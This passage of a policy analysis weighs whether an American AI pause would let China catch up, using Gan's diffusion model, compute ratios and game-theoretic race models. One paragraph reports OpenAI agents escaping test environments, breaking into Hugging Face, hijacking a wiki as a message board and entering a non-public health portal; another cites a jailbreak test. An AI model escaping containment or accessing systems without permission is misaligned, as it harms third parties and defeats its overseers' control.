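1. Before the halt, the follower keeps pace with the leader across a gap of G₀. Its lag in months, which is the leader's lead, is the gap divided by the speed: L = G₀ / (a + δG₀).
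2. The leader halts. The gap now shrinks at the follower's speed, so after *t* months it is G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ.
3. The gap reaches zero after T = ln(1 + u) / δ months, where u = δG₀/a compares diffusion with own research at the moment of the halt.
4. Dividing the catch-up time by the lead gives T/L = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u.

The last expression depends only on *u*. If diffusion contributes nothing, *u* is zero, and a leader that stops stays ahead for exactly the length of time it was ahead when it stopped. The more the follower depends on diffusion, the longer the leader stays ahead.

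For a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, T/L is 2, which requires *u* to be about 3.9. Diffusion then accounts for u/(1 + u), or 80%, of the follower's progress before the halt, and own research for the other 20%. The share δ comes to about 13% of the remaining gap each month. With those values the formula gives the following course:

| Months after the halt | Gap left, in months of progress at the old pace | Follower's speed, compared with its old pace |
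|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 67% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 45% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 12 | 0 | 20% |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first half of the year, but a leader that halted for six months would still be ahead.

Gan also solves for leads of four and eight months, keeping the catch-up time at 12:

| Lead | Catch-up time divided by lead | Progress from diffusion | Progress from own research |
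|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.0 | 94% | 6% |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 80% | 20% |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 58% | 42% |

Gan takes both the lead and the 12 months from the AI Futures Project and calculates what they imply about diffusion, so these percentages aren't measurements of China's dependence. The 12 months is that group's judgement, which Lifland and colleagues give without a calculation, and Gan's paper can't count as a second source for it. Readers can use the formula to test that judgement, since anyone who doubts that 80% of Chinese progress comes from diffusion should also doubt the 12 months.

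The catch-up may take less than 12 months. Gan's fuller version of the model assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute. With a six-month lag, it gives a 12-month catch-up only if the follower's own research runs at 13% of the speed the leader would reach with the same models, which implies that the follower has only 1.7% of the leader's compute. Epoch AI estimates that the real difference in compute between companies is about tenfold, which would put the follower's speed at 32%. Gan also ran the model with speeds of 27% and 42%, and the catch-up took 9.1 and 7.6 months. If compute is a fair guide to research speed, eight or nine months is therefore a better estimate than 12. Chinese developers may also lack things other than compute, which would make the catch-up longer.

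Outside the AI Futures Project, scaling01 gives a similar estimate of nine to 11 months from the launch of Mythos Preview until China matches it. But that forecast rests on a trend from years when American models kept improving and Chinese developers could keep copying them. If diffusion matters as much as Gan's main case implies, China would take longer to catch up if American developers halted.

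Gan's smooth curve leaves out two possibilities that would shorten the catch-up. Stealing the leader's weights would let the follower catch up in a day. And if the leader's researchers kept publishing during the halt, diffusion would not slow as the follower narrowed the gap.

### How far a leader can slow down and stay ahead

If the leader slows to a steady speed *v* instead of stopping, the gap moves towards (*v* − *a*)/δ. If both continue for long enough, the follower overtakes the leader only when *v* is less than *a*, the speed of the follower's own research. Copying doesn't affect this condition because the follower has nobody to copy once it is in front.

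With a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, *a* is 20% of the old pace, so the leader could slow by 80% without losing first place. But it would lose most of its lead. At half its old speed, the gap would settle at about 2.2 months of progress instead of six, and if the leader then had to stop completely, the follower would catch up in just under seven months instead of 12. Gan stresses this loss because a state that looks only at who is ahead would miss it.

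In the fuller model, where compute grows, the leader must use a minimum share of its compute for capabilities research to stay ahead. Gan puts this minimum at only 0.86%, compared with a normal share of 50%. If the leader uses 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. At 5%, the leader stays ahead throughout, but if it halted when its lead was smallest, the follower would catch up in four and a half months.

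The minimum is so low only because Gan assumes the follower does so little research. In effect, the leader has to match the compute that the follower puts into research. If the follower had a tenth of the leader's compute and used half of it for research, the minimum would be 5%. That is still well below the 19% that Larsen and Dean's worked example of a compute cap would leave for capabilities research, so the United States should stay in first place under a cap of that size.

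A leader that loses first place might also regain it. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader pauses for three years and the follower overtakes it. The leader's compute keeps growing during the pause, and less than four months after restarting, it becomes the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This result again depends on the follower's own research being slow.

### Would an American pause slow the whole world?

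If American models drive Chinese progress, a pause by the United States alone might hold everyone back. In *America First*, mtslive suggests that such a pause could be nearly as effective as global action and much faster to arrange. mtslive calls this speculation and, to settle it, asks for a measurement of how much of each non-American release derives from the public capabilities of American models.

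Gan's formula supports a weaker version of the claim. In the six-month case, the world's most capable AI does not improve for a year, then improves at China's pace, a fifth of the old one. But the slowdown ends with China in the lead and accelerating, because in Gan's fuller model the follower's research capacity doubles every year and better models further speed up its research. With the stronger follower that a tenfold compute gap implies, the frontier would not advance for eight or nine months, and would then advance at nearly half the old pace.

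The Chinese results after GPT-4 fit the idea that followers slow down as they close in. The best score rose by more than five points between late September and November 2023, but by only about eight in the next six months. This is weak evidence because it rests on three models, one of them small. It also doesn't address the harder question of what happens once China has drawn level and no leader is standing still.

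Whether China would press on from there depends partly on what its government chooses. thezvi thinks Beijing follows closely behind American companies on purpose, and that switching to leading would be difficult, expensive and slow even if America fully paused. If so, the worldwide slowdown would last longer. But if the Chinese government saw a chance to take the lead, it would have more reason than it has now to pay for the switch, and Gan's *a* would then rise during the pause.

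mtslive also imagines American companies slowing only their public releases. That would starve distillation and protect the American lead, but the frontier would keep moving out of sight.

### Could better security during a pause widen the lead?

Lifland and colleagues suggest that a pause could leave the United States further ahead than racing would, though they call this possible rather than likely. They argue that if companies race to superhuman AI with their present security, China may steal it almost as soon as it exists, making the lead worthless. If companies hold capabilities back while they improve security, there will be less to steal in the meantime, and the strongest models will be better protected when they are built.

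In Gan's model, halving the diffusion rate δ lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, which is roughly the aim of chip controls, lengthens it to 13.3 months, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. In the six-month case, small cuts to diffusion and to the follower's own research are equally useful, with a 10% cut to either adding about 0.6 months.

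Slower diffusion helps a leader more after it restarts than during the pause, because the gap eventually settles at a size inversely proportional to δ. Suppose the leader in the six-month case pauses for six months, then restarts at its old speed, having permanently halved diffusion through better security. It restarts with a lead of 1.9 months and regains its original six about eight months later. Its lead then moves towards 12 months, so on these numbers better security eventually adds more to the lead than the pause takes away.

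But a leader that halved diffusion without pausing would do better, so the argument holds only if the security work requires a pause. Preventing distillation doesn't seem to require one. Anthropic built its October defences while continuing to release new models, and GLM-5.5 was late without any American halt. The case is stronger for theft of weights, because protecting data centres against a foreign intelligence service takes time, and a company that keeps training meanwhile will have better models to lose before the work is done. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to help protect frontier models from theft, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*, but such an order doesn't make data centres secure immediately.

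Halving diffusion would also be hard, because δ includes published methods and the movement of staff, which locks and account bans barely affect. Even distillation tends to continue by another route when one is blocked. Anthropic warned in October that if only some providers defended themselves, the copying would move to those that did not. Just Security adds that Chinese laboratories that never used an American model can pick up the extracted capabilities from the open weights and papers of Chinese laboratories that did.

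## What do leading states fear from losing their lead?

How much it would matter if China caught up within eight to 12 months depends on what a lead in AI is worth. American officials, AI companies and columnists mostly think it is worth a great deal. Their case against a pause has four premises:

1. A pause shrinks the lead.
2. The lead brings decisive military or economic power.
3. China would use that power worse than the United States, or build it less carefully.
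4. A state that loses the lead cannot regain it.

The argument holds only if all four claims are true. If a lead doesn't bring decisive power, or a state can regain a lost lead, losing some of that lead is a drawback to weigh against the safety a pause provides.

### A pause shrinks the lead

Hardly anyone disputes that the United States would lose ground if it halted alone. Thiessen (2026), in the Washington Post column *The AI danger that matters most?*, warns that a freeze would hand the advantage to Beijing. A pause might also speed China up. In *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten post about a 2023 debate, Scott Alexander reports Nora Belrose's prediction that governments outside a pause would invest more in AI to leap ahead while they could, and that the researchers who cared least about safety would go to work in those countries.

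Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects even to pacing. He sees two ways to win, reaching superintelligence first or owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, and he thinks Amodei's plan threatens both. Inspections and recalls, he argues, require an owner who keeps control of a model, and nobody controls a model that anyone can download. This is a fair complaint about the rules, but slowing down the best American models would do little harm to the United States in the open-weight market. Those models were closed long before anyone proposed pacing, and China already leads in open-weight models, as Leavy says himself (people downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months).

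Amodei accepts the premise but draws a milder conclusion. As Bauschard (2026) summarises the September essay in *The Race to What?*, Amodei thinks companies in democracies can slow down, but only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party.

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, that pacing might not slow AI development overall. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and a steadier company might have avoided them. Those delays are about as long as the two months that Lifland expects to lose from a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Mild pacing could therefore save as much time as it takes, provided that going slower does prevent such setbacks, but a year-long halt could not.

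### The lead brings decisive power

Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, is the American government's chief spokesman for this view. In June 2026 he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). By September he was saying that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI*, 2026). The idea predates the current administration. *the free world must prevail*, from Situational Awareness by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. Amodei agrees with Bessent, and says that if China led, it could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

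Anthropic's *2028*, a May 2026 policy paper, explains how a lead of a few months might turn into power. China's military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic argues that when a new model is better at targeting or finding software flaws, a government can field it "in weeks, not years". Better AI would also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so the lead would spread to other technologies.

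Anthropic's best example of the danger of losing the lead is its own Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. With access to it, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have exploited bugs like those before anyone fixed them.

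Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he doubts that any of this amounts to domination. He asks what a country is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other has AI in more of its factories, vehicles and hospitals. A higher benchmark score is not enough to field a drone, which also takes minerals, components, factories, trained engineers and an army that knows how to use it. He thinks a specific gap would matter, such as a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could neither detect nor counter.

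Bauschard is right about drones that nobody has built yet, and Anthropic is right about new software for drones that an army already owns. This gives the United States some reason to worry, because if China has the stronger robotics industry, as Bauschard thinks it might, a small Chinese lead in models could matter more on the battlefield than an American lead of the same size.

A lead of a few months clearly matters in cyber conflict, but it fades. Once Firefox's developers have fixed a bug, a Chinese model that arrives later can't exploit it. So the value of such a lead depends a good deal on whether the leader uses it for defence.

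Anthropic's own paper is more cautious than Bessent. It calls the word "race" misleading because there is no finish line, and it accepts that China could make up for slightly weaker models by putting them to use faster. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises what it describes as a common belief among American policymakers, that whoever first reaches something like artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) wins outright. A lead of months would bring domination only if AI improved so fast that weapons advanced by a generation in that time, or if the leader used those months to disable its rival.

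The second possibility makes a large lead dangerous too. In a 2025 report cited by Bauschard, FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. Anthropic instead expects that an overwhelming American lead would deter aggression. There is little evidence for either prediction, since no country has yet held such a lead in AI.

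### China would use the power worse, or build it less carefully

The claim about how authoritarian governments would use AI is mainly about repression. These governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and Anthropic fears that AI will remove that need. Chinese agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications in Xinjiang. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, drew a cruder contrast, calling America the superhero and China the supervillain of the AI contest, according to an article on Senator Jim Banks's website in June.

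Anthropic notes that as of 2025 only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any results of safety evaluations, and none had disclosed evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. It also cites a CAISI test of DeepSeek's R1-0528 that used a common *jailbreak*, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Chinese companies also often release their models as open weights, which lets anyone remove any safeguards.

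This is good evidence that Chinese models are easier to misuse, but much weaker evidence about which country is likelier to lose control of its AI. Amodei writes that Chinese projects would run alignment risks "that US companies are carefully preventing", but the US record doesn't support that description. According to Parrack, over the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, broke into the AI company Hugging Face, took over a German software wiki to use as a message board and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Chinese companies may have had incidents that nobody reported, or their models may have been too weak to cause them.

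Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming, when he turns to China, that it will remain an obedient tool of whichever state builds it. It can be reasonable to fear both a loss of control and China taking the lead, because nobody knows whether control will fail. But if it does fail, it matters much less whose AI it was, so the more likely a loss of control seems, the less a state can expect to gain from being first.

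China may also have different aims. Kyle Chan told a House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI throughout manufacturing, health care, research and government services, rather than to build AGI. A government with that aim might not rush to build the most dangerous systems, even if its companies caught up. This is only modestly reassuring, because Chan adds that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for defence and attack, and a government's aims can change when an opportunity appears.

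### A lost lead cannot be regained

Thiessen takes this premise from Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril. Brose thinks a state that falls behind in AI may never catch up, because better AI builds better AI and so the leading state improves faster. By contrast, if the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in intercontinental missiles, the United States could have caught up by building them faster.

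If leads compounded as Brose describes, the gap between the United States and China should have widened. American developers have had the best models and far more compute since 2023, but China has stayed within months of them. Brose could reply that until recently AI did little of the work of AI research. Amodei dates the change to roughly the summer of 2026. If that is right, the earlier record may be a poor guide. But if the leading state tends to pull away, the United States has some room to slow down. Brose's argument is therefore a much better objection to a long halt than to pacing.

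If the United States fell behind, it could also try to catch up by methods China has used. American companies could read Chinese papers and distil Chinese models. But Anthropic observes that Chinese laboratories now seem to be keeping their best models to themselves, which might leave American companies with less to work with. The main American resource would be chips, so catching up would depend heavily on whether a large advantage in compute can make up for slightly worse models.

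### Nine times the compute

Parrack argues that the American advantage worth protecting is a lead of several years in compute, rather than one of a few months in research. He puts total American compute at about nine times China's. Other estimates are fairly close. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, by Dan Wang, gives a ratio of roughly seven. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) attributed 77% of the compute it counted to the United States and 12% to China, a ratio of a little over six.

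The gap between individual companies is smaller. Parrack estimates that one leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. Speed increases less than compute because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The speedup is close to the square root of 3.5, and Gan's fuller model also uses a square-root rule.

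An American company could therefore match its Chinese rival's research speed with less than a third of its own research compute and use the rest for safety and security. If it instead used twice as much compute as its rival, it would by the same rule be about 1.4 times as fast and still have over 40% of its compute left. On this account, the United States can give up some of its lead and then rebuild it.

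The other use of compute is deployment, which means running finished models as workers in the economy or the military. If China puts half its compute into research and the United States matches that amount, the United States has about 17 times as much left for deployment as China. This is why Parrack calls the ninefold US advantage in total compute a floor. The first row below is his case, and the others vary it. Each row counts China's total compute as 1, of which 0.5 goes to research.

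| Assumption | American compute | Spent on research | Left to deploy | Compared with China's remaining 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States matches China's research | 9 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 17 times |
| It spends twice as much as China on research | 9 | 1 | 8 | 16 times |
| Each of four American companies matches all of China's research | 9 | 2 | 7 | 14 times |
| The true ratio is seven | 7 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 13 times |
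| China doubles its compute | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 8 times |

Parrack considers three ways this could go wrong. One is that China might pool its compute while American companies, which compete with one another and face antitrust law, could not. By his figures, this would not be fatal, since he thinks each American frontier laboratory could match half of all Chinese compute with a small fraction of its own. That depends on how much of America's compute those laboratories hold. If four equal companies held all of it, each would have 2.25 times as much as a fully pooled China and, by the square-root rule, would still do research 1.5 times as fast. If they held only half of it, each would have barely more compute than China and almost no advantage in speed.

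Export controls might also fail. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them is the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic expects Huawei to produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, so China's supply still depends heavily on political choices by America and its allies about what to let through. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, describes American policy as split between making deals with China and enforcing the controls, and expects something in between. A collapse of the controls would hurt the United States whether or not it had slowed down, but it would have a smaller lead to fall back on if it had. It should have some warning, because chips take time to make and install. Even a doubling of Chinese compute would leave the United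 States well ahead in deployment, as the last row of the table shows.

The remaining danger is that the United States misjudges its pace and loses the lead by accident. Parrack's figures suggest that it could win the lead back through faster research. In the meantime, if the two countries' models were about equally good, America could run roughly nine times as many AI workers, enough to assign several defenders to each Chinese attacker. But if China's models were better, nine weaker defenders might be no use against an attacker that finds flaws none of them can see. America's 1.9-fold advantage in research speed also assumes equally good models. If better models made China's research more than 1.9 times as productive as America's, China would keep pulling away. Brose has this case in mind, and Parrack's figures don't rule it out. They do show that China would need a large advantage in models,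 more than a brief lead on a leaderboard.

Parrack's argument supports pacing much better than it supports a halt, because chips give an advantage in research only if they are used for it. If American research is 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research, China moves at about 53% of the American speed. That is faster than the 42% in Gan's fastest run, so on Parrack's figures China might catch up with a halted United States in less than that run's 7.6 months.

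### Spending the lead on safety

If a lead is worth having, that might be mainly because the leader can use it up on a pause. Alexander calls this a "Surgical Pause" in *Pause For Thought*. The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter had so little support among the debate's participants that the organisers could not find anyone to defend it. A surgical pause would instead begin just before someone builds dangerous AI, because safety researchers learn more from stronger models, and would last slightly less time than the leader's lead. If China is two years behind, Alexander writes, the right length seems to be 1.9999 years.

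A single laboratory could do this without waiting for a treaty if it was far enough ahead. OpenAI and an earlier version of DeepMind had both promised something similar, though Alexander did not find the two promises equally believable.

He also warns that a leader may not know when it is on the verge of dangerous AI. It could pause too early and use up its lead while there is little to learn, or pause too late to avoid the danger. The AI Futures Project would start aggressive pacing around when AI fully automates software engineering, but its members' median forecasts for that range from 2027 to 2030. Lifland and colleagues also worry that by the time everyone agrees AI has reached that milestone, it may have reached a more dangerous one.

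A leader also may not know how large its lead is. The 2026 estimates of China's lag range from under two months to nine months. Suppose the United States thinks China needs 12 months to catch up and halts for 11, when China really needs eight. China would then be ahead for the last three months of the pause. If the United States instead underestimates its lead, it restarts with some of that lead unused, which is a much smaller loss for anyone who accepts the four premises. Alexander says supporters of the idea therefore recommend caution about both when to pause and for how long. He adds that this caution, taken far enough, was an argument against pausing in 2023.

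A pause of 1.9999 years also leaves the winner less than an hour ahead. If the dangerous period lasts months rather than a single moment, a leader that has used its whole lead at the start has none left for the rest of that period.

Amodei thinks democracies can slow AI development by as much time as they are ahead. He thinks "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment research. The present lead is too short for that. Anthropic thinks stricter export controls and an end to distillation attacks could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, about the time Amodei wants. But Anthropic also wants that lead for setting international rules, deterring aggression and bargaining with Beijing, and the United States would no longer have it for those purposes once it had used the months for safety.

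### Should the United States halt first?

Amodei refuses to stop or pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that developers could not build it safely. According to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers worries about China by saying that America has other ways to restrain it and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. So Amodei uses the four premises to argue against a halt but not against a moderate slowdown.

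The AI Futures Project's plan calls for halting at once and resuming slowly only if talks with China fail. The group's position was less firm in August, when its members disagreed about whether aggressive pacing would already be clearly good or roughly neutral. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He doesn't think researchers are a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help.

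Lifland and colleagues imagine assessors who put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if development goes at full speed. Domestic regulation that kept the United States ahead of China might reduce it to about 40%. These numbers are illustrative, but even the lower one is far above the very small risk that Amodei thinks the right choices can achieve. Larsen and Dean likewise think the year their compute cap would gain is probably not enough, and want to use it to set up a more durable regime.

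The disagreement is therefore largely about how long safety will take. If a year or two is enough, the United States can perhaps get that time by extending its lead and then slowing down while still ahead, and an agreement with China is welcome but not essential. If safety takes many years, no lead that anyone expects will be long enough, and only an agreement can provide the time. In that case, the months of lead that the United States loses by halting early could not have made it safe anyway. This is a good argument if there is a reasonable chance of an agreement. Otherwise, a halt uses up months that still had some value.

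It is hard to say how likely China is to respond. Bessent said in May that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails only because America was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Lifland expects a pause to show Beijing that Washington is serious. The dialogue that Bessent outlined in November covers model testing and communication about serious incidents, but *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports no commitment to slow down. In testimony to a House committee, Beall (2025) suggested that America compete with China commercially and militarily but be open to a narrow dialogue, and perhaps a verifiable deal, on superintelligence, because the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived".

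If talks fail, the plan to resume slowly faces a problem that Belrose raised in 2023. Progress in countries outside a pause limits how long the pause can last, and as those countries catch up, political pressure grows to lift it all at once. The restart also can't be too slow if the leading state is to stay in front. Gan puts the minimum speed at a fifth of the old pace in the six-month case, but it rises to about half if Parrack is right about relative research speeds.

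## Do rivals take more risks when the gap is small?

Letting China catch up could make AI development riskier or safer. When two states are almost level, a little extra speed could decide which of them wins, so both may skip safety tests they would otherwise run. But a state that is well behind may gamble on a technology it doesn't yet understand, because careful work will only bring it in second. Narrowing the gap could make that state less desperate and development safer. Formal models support both views, depending on their assumptions.

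### When a small lead decides everything

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) offer the simplest model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between them, so if enmity is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

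Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.4 ahead, and enmity is 0.8. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7, the follower could win by choosing one just under 0.3. Winning would be worth about 0.3 to the follower, and letting the leader win only 0.14 (0.7 × 0.2), so the follower would cut its precautions and win. To prevent this, the leader lowers its own safety level to 0.5. The follower could then win only with a safety level below 0.1, and winning would be worth no more to it than letting the leader win (0.5 × 0.2).

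In general, the leader's safety equals the gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The risk of disaster is whatever remains:

risk = 1 − gap / enmity

| Gap (enmity 0.8) | Leader's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

In this model, risk rises steadily as the gap narrows, and teams that are exactly level are certain to cause a disaster. Adding teams raises the risk, because the top two tend to be closer together in a larger field. With enmity at 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average risk is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. A threshold pause that let several states reach the same limit would therefore be worse in the model than one that let only China reach it.

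These results depend on the highest score winning for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace that certainty with a probability. If *k* is a state's score, state *i* beats state *j* with probability

e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

The number *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race, or how reliably a state with a small lead wins. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52% of the time when *m* is 1, 73% when it is 10 and over 99% when it is 50.

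When both states know the gap, the danger is still greatest when they are level, but its size depends on decisiveness (*m*). If *m* is low, cutting corners on safety hardly improves a state's chances of winning, so both choose more safety. As *m* approaches zero, neither takes any risk. In the first model, level rivals are certain to cause a disaster only because the slightest advantage wins the race.

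Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to show how a race can become more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it invested heavily in the project. An AI race likewise becomes more decisive as developers get better at predicting what they will gain from extra compute. Whether coming first in AI brings a lasting advantage is a separate and disputed question.

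### What rivals know about the gap

A state can respond only to the gap it thinks exists. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing more about the teams' capabilities mostly raises the risk of disaster. With two teams, enmity set to 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the average risk is zero if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The risk rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42% if every team knows everything.

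Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge can also help. Some rivals learn they are close and cut corners, while others learn they are far apart and relax. The first effect is stronger in very decisive races and the second in less decisive ones. In the example they plot, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous condition once *m* exceeds about 6. Leaderboards make the gap between the United States and China unusually public, so a headline that China has caught up could add to the danger, even if the true gap is still several months.

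A mistaken belief about the gap sped up the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, and by 1957 the US Air Force privately expected them to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States responded by building its own as fast as it could. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their model, so it doesn't test whether the model is right. The Americans raced because they thought they were far behind, which fits the second intuition at least as well as the first.

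In the model so far, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a case where the loser's precautions affect the risk, as they would if both states tested dangerous systems during the race. When neither state knows its own capability, enmity is 0.9 and both states' precautions matter equally, each state chooses 45% less safety than when only the winner's precautions matter. A state that loses gets little from its own caution, because its caution mainly protects a rival's victory that it didn't want.

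### When the follower gambles

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) let states wait. Two states gain knowledge of a technology over time, and in each period they decide whether to deploy it and how powerful a version to use. Choosing a more powerful version improves a state's chances of coming first, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the rival too. A state that waits long enough masters the technology and can use it safely, but its rival may win first. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race reduces it by *e*, which is again less than 1.

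A simplified example shows why the follower might gamble. Suppose it will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 20% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of failing harmlessly and losing anyway. Let the harm to the follower be 1 from a disaster, *e* (its enmity) from losing and 0 from winning. The expected harm is then *e* if it waits and 0.2 + 0.5*e* if it deploys, so deploying is the better choice when enmity is above 0.4. If the follower's technology were weaker, with only a 5% chance of winning and the same chance of disaster, enmity would have to be above 0.8.

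In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, closing the gap can therefore raise or lower total risk. If enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, the follower holds back until it has caught up, so total risk rises as the gap closes. If enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, it takes risks while it is behind and may provoke the leader into taking more too, so total risk falls when it catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to the end of a footrace. Runners who are far behind give up, and runners who are neck and neck are unlikely to cheat if they might be caught. A runner who is slightly behind is more tempted to cheat, because that is their only chance of winning.

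Unlike the first model, this one assumes that waiting makes the technology safer, which gives a state that has drawn level a reason to be patient. It also assumes that a follower can cause a disaster with inferior technology, without first overtaking the leader. Both assumptions seem reasonable for AI. But when there are several equilibria (stable pairs of strategies), Stafford and colleagues calculate total risk for the least dangerous one, so the risk from real states could be higher.

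China is roughly four to eight months behind and looks like a capable follower. Whether it is also a hostile one is less clear, and depends on how much Beijing would mind losing to America. If Chan is right that Chinese policymakers care mainly about using AI throughout the economy, their hostility, *e*, may be moderate. In that case China has little reason to gamble now, and catching up would make the race more dangerous. Greater hostility would reverse that conclusion.

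Safety research can also increase total risk in this model. In an example with enmity at 0.3, both states hold back if deploying the most powerful version they can build carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster. If research reduces that risk to just under 17%, both deploy it at once and the total risk goes up. Larger improvements eventually reduce total risk, but a pause that made AI only a little safer might lead both sides to use it sooner.

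Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a bargain in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, such rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is moderate. Here too, narrowing the gap could help or hurt, depending on how large it was to begin with.

### An experiment with 338 people

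In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online, paired them and told each to play a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid slightly more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

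Playing Unsafe put only a player's own earnings at risk, and only if that player won. A winner who had played Unsafe throughout had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance, depending on the group, of losing all earnings from the race. Playing Unsafe half the time halved that chance.

Over nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would average about 61 points in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Participants nevertheless chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both higher-risk groups, compared with 64% in the 10% group. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found practically no difference (0.03 standard deviations). The 10% group differed from each of the others by about a third of a standard deviation. Participants' general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice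 of gambles, didn't predict their choices.

The opponent's last move was the best predictor of whether people chose Unsafe. In the simpler regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.4 times as high after the opponent had just chosen it. This result held in every version of the analysis that included the opponent's move. The analysis covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

The effect in the paper's title is much weaker. In the fullest regression, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind went with 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe. That estimate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.11). In the simpler regression, players who were ahead were instead slightly more inclined to choose Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance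 and caution against reading the associations as causal.

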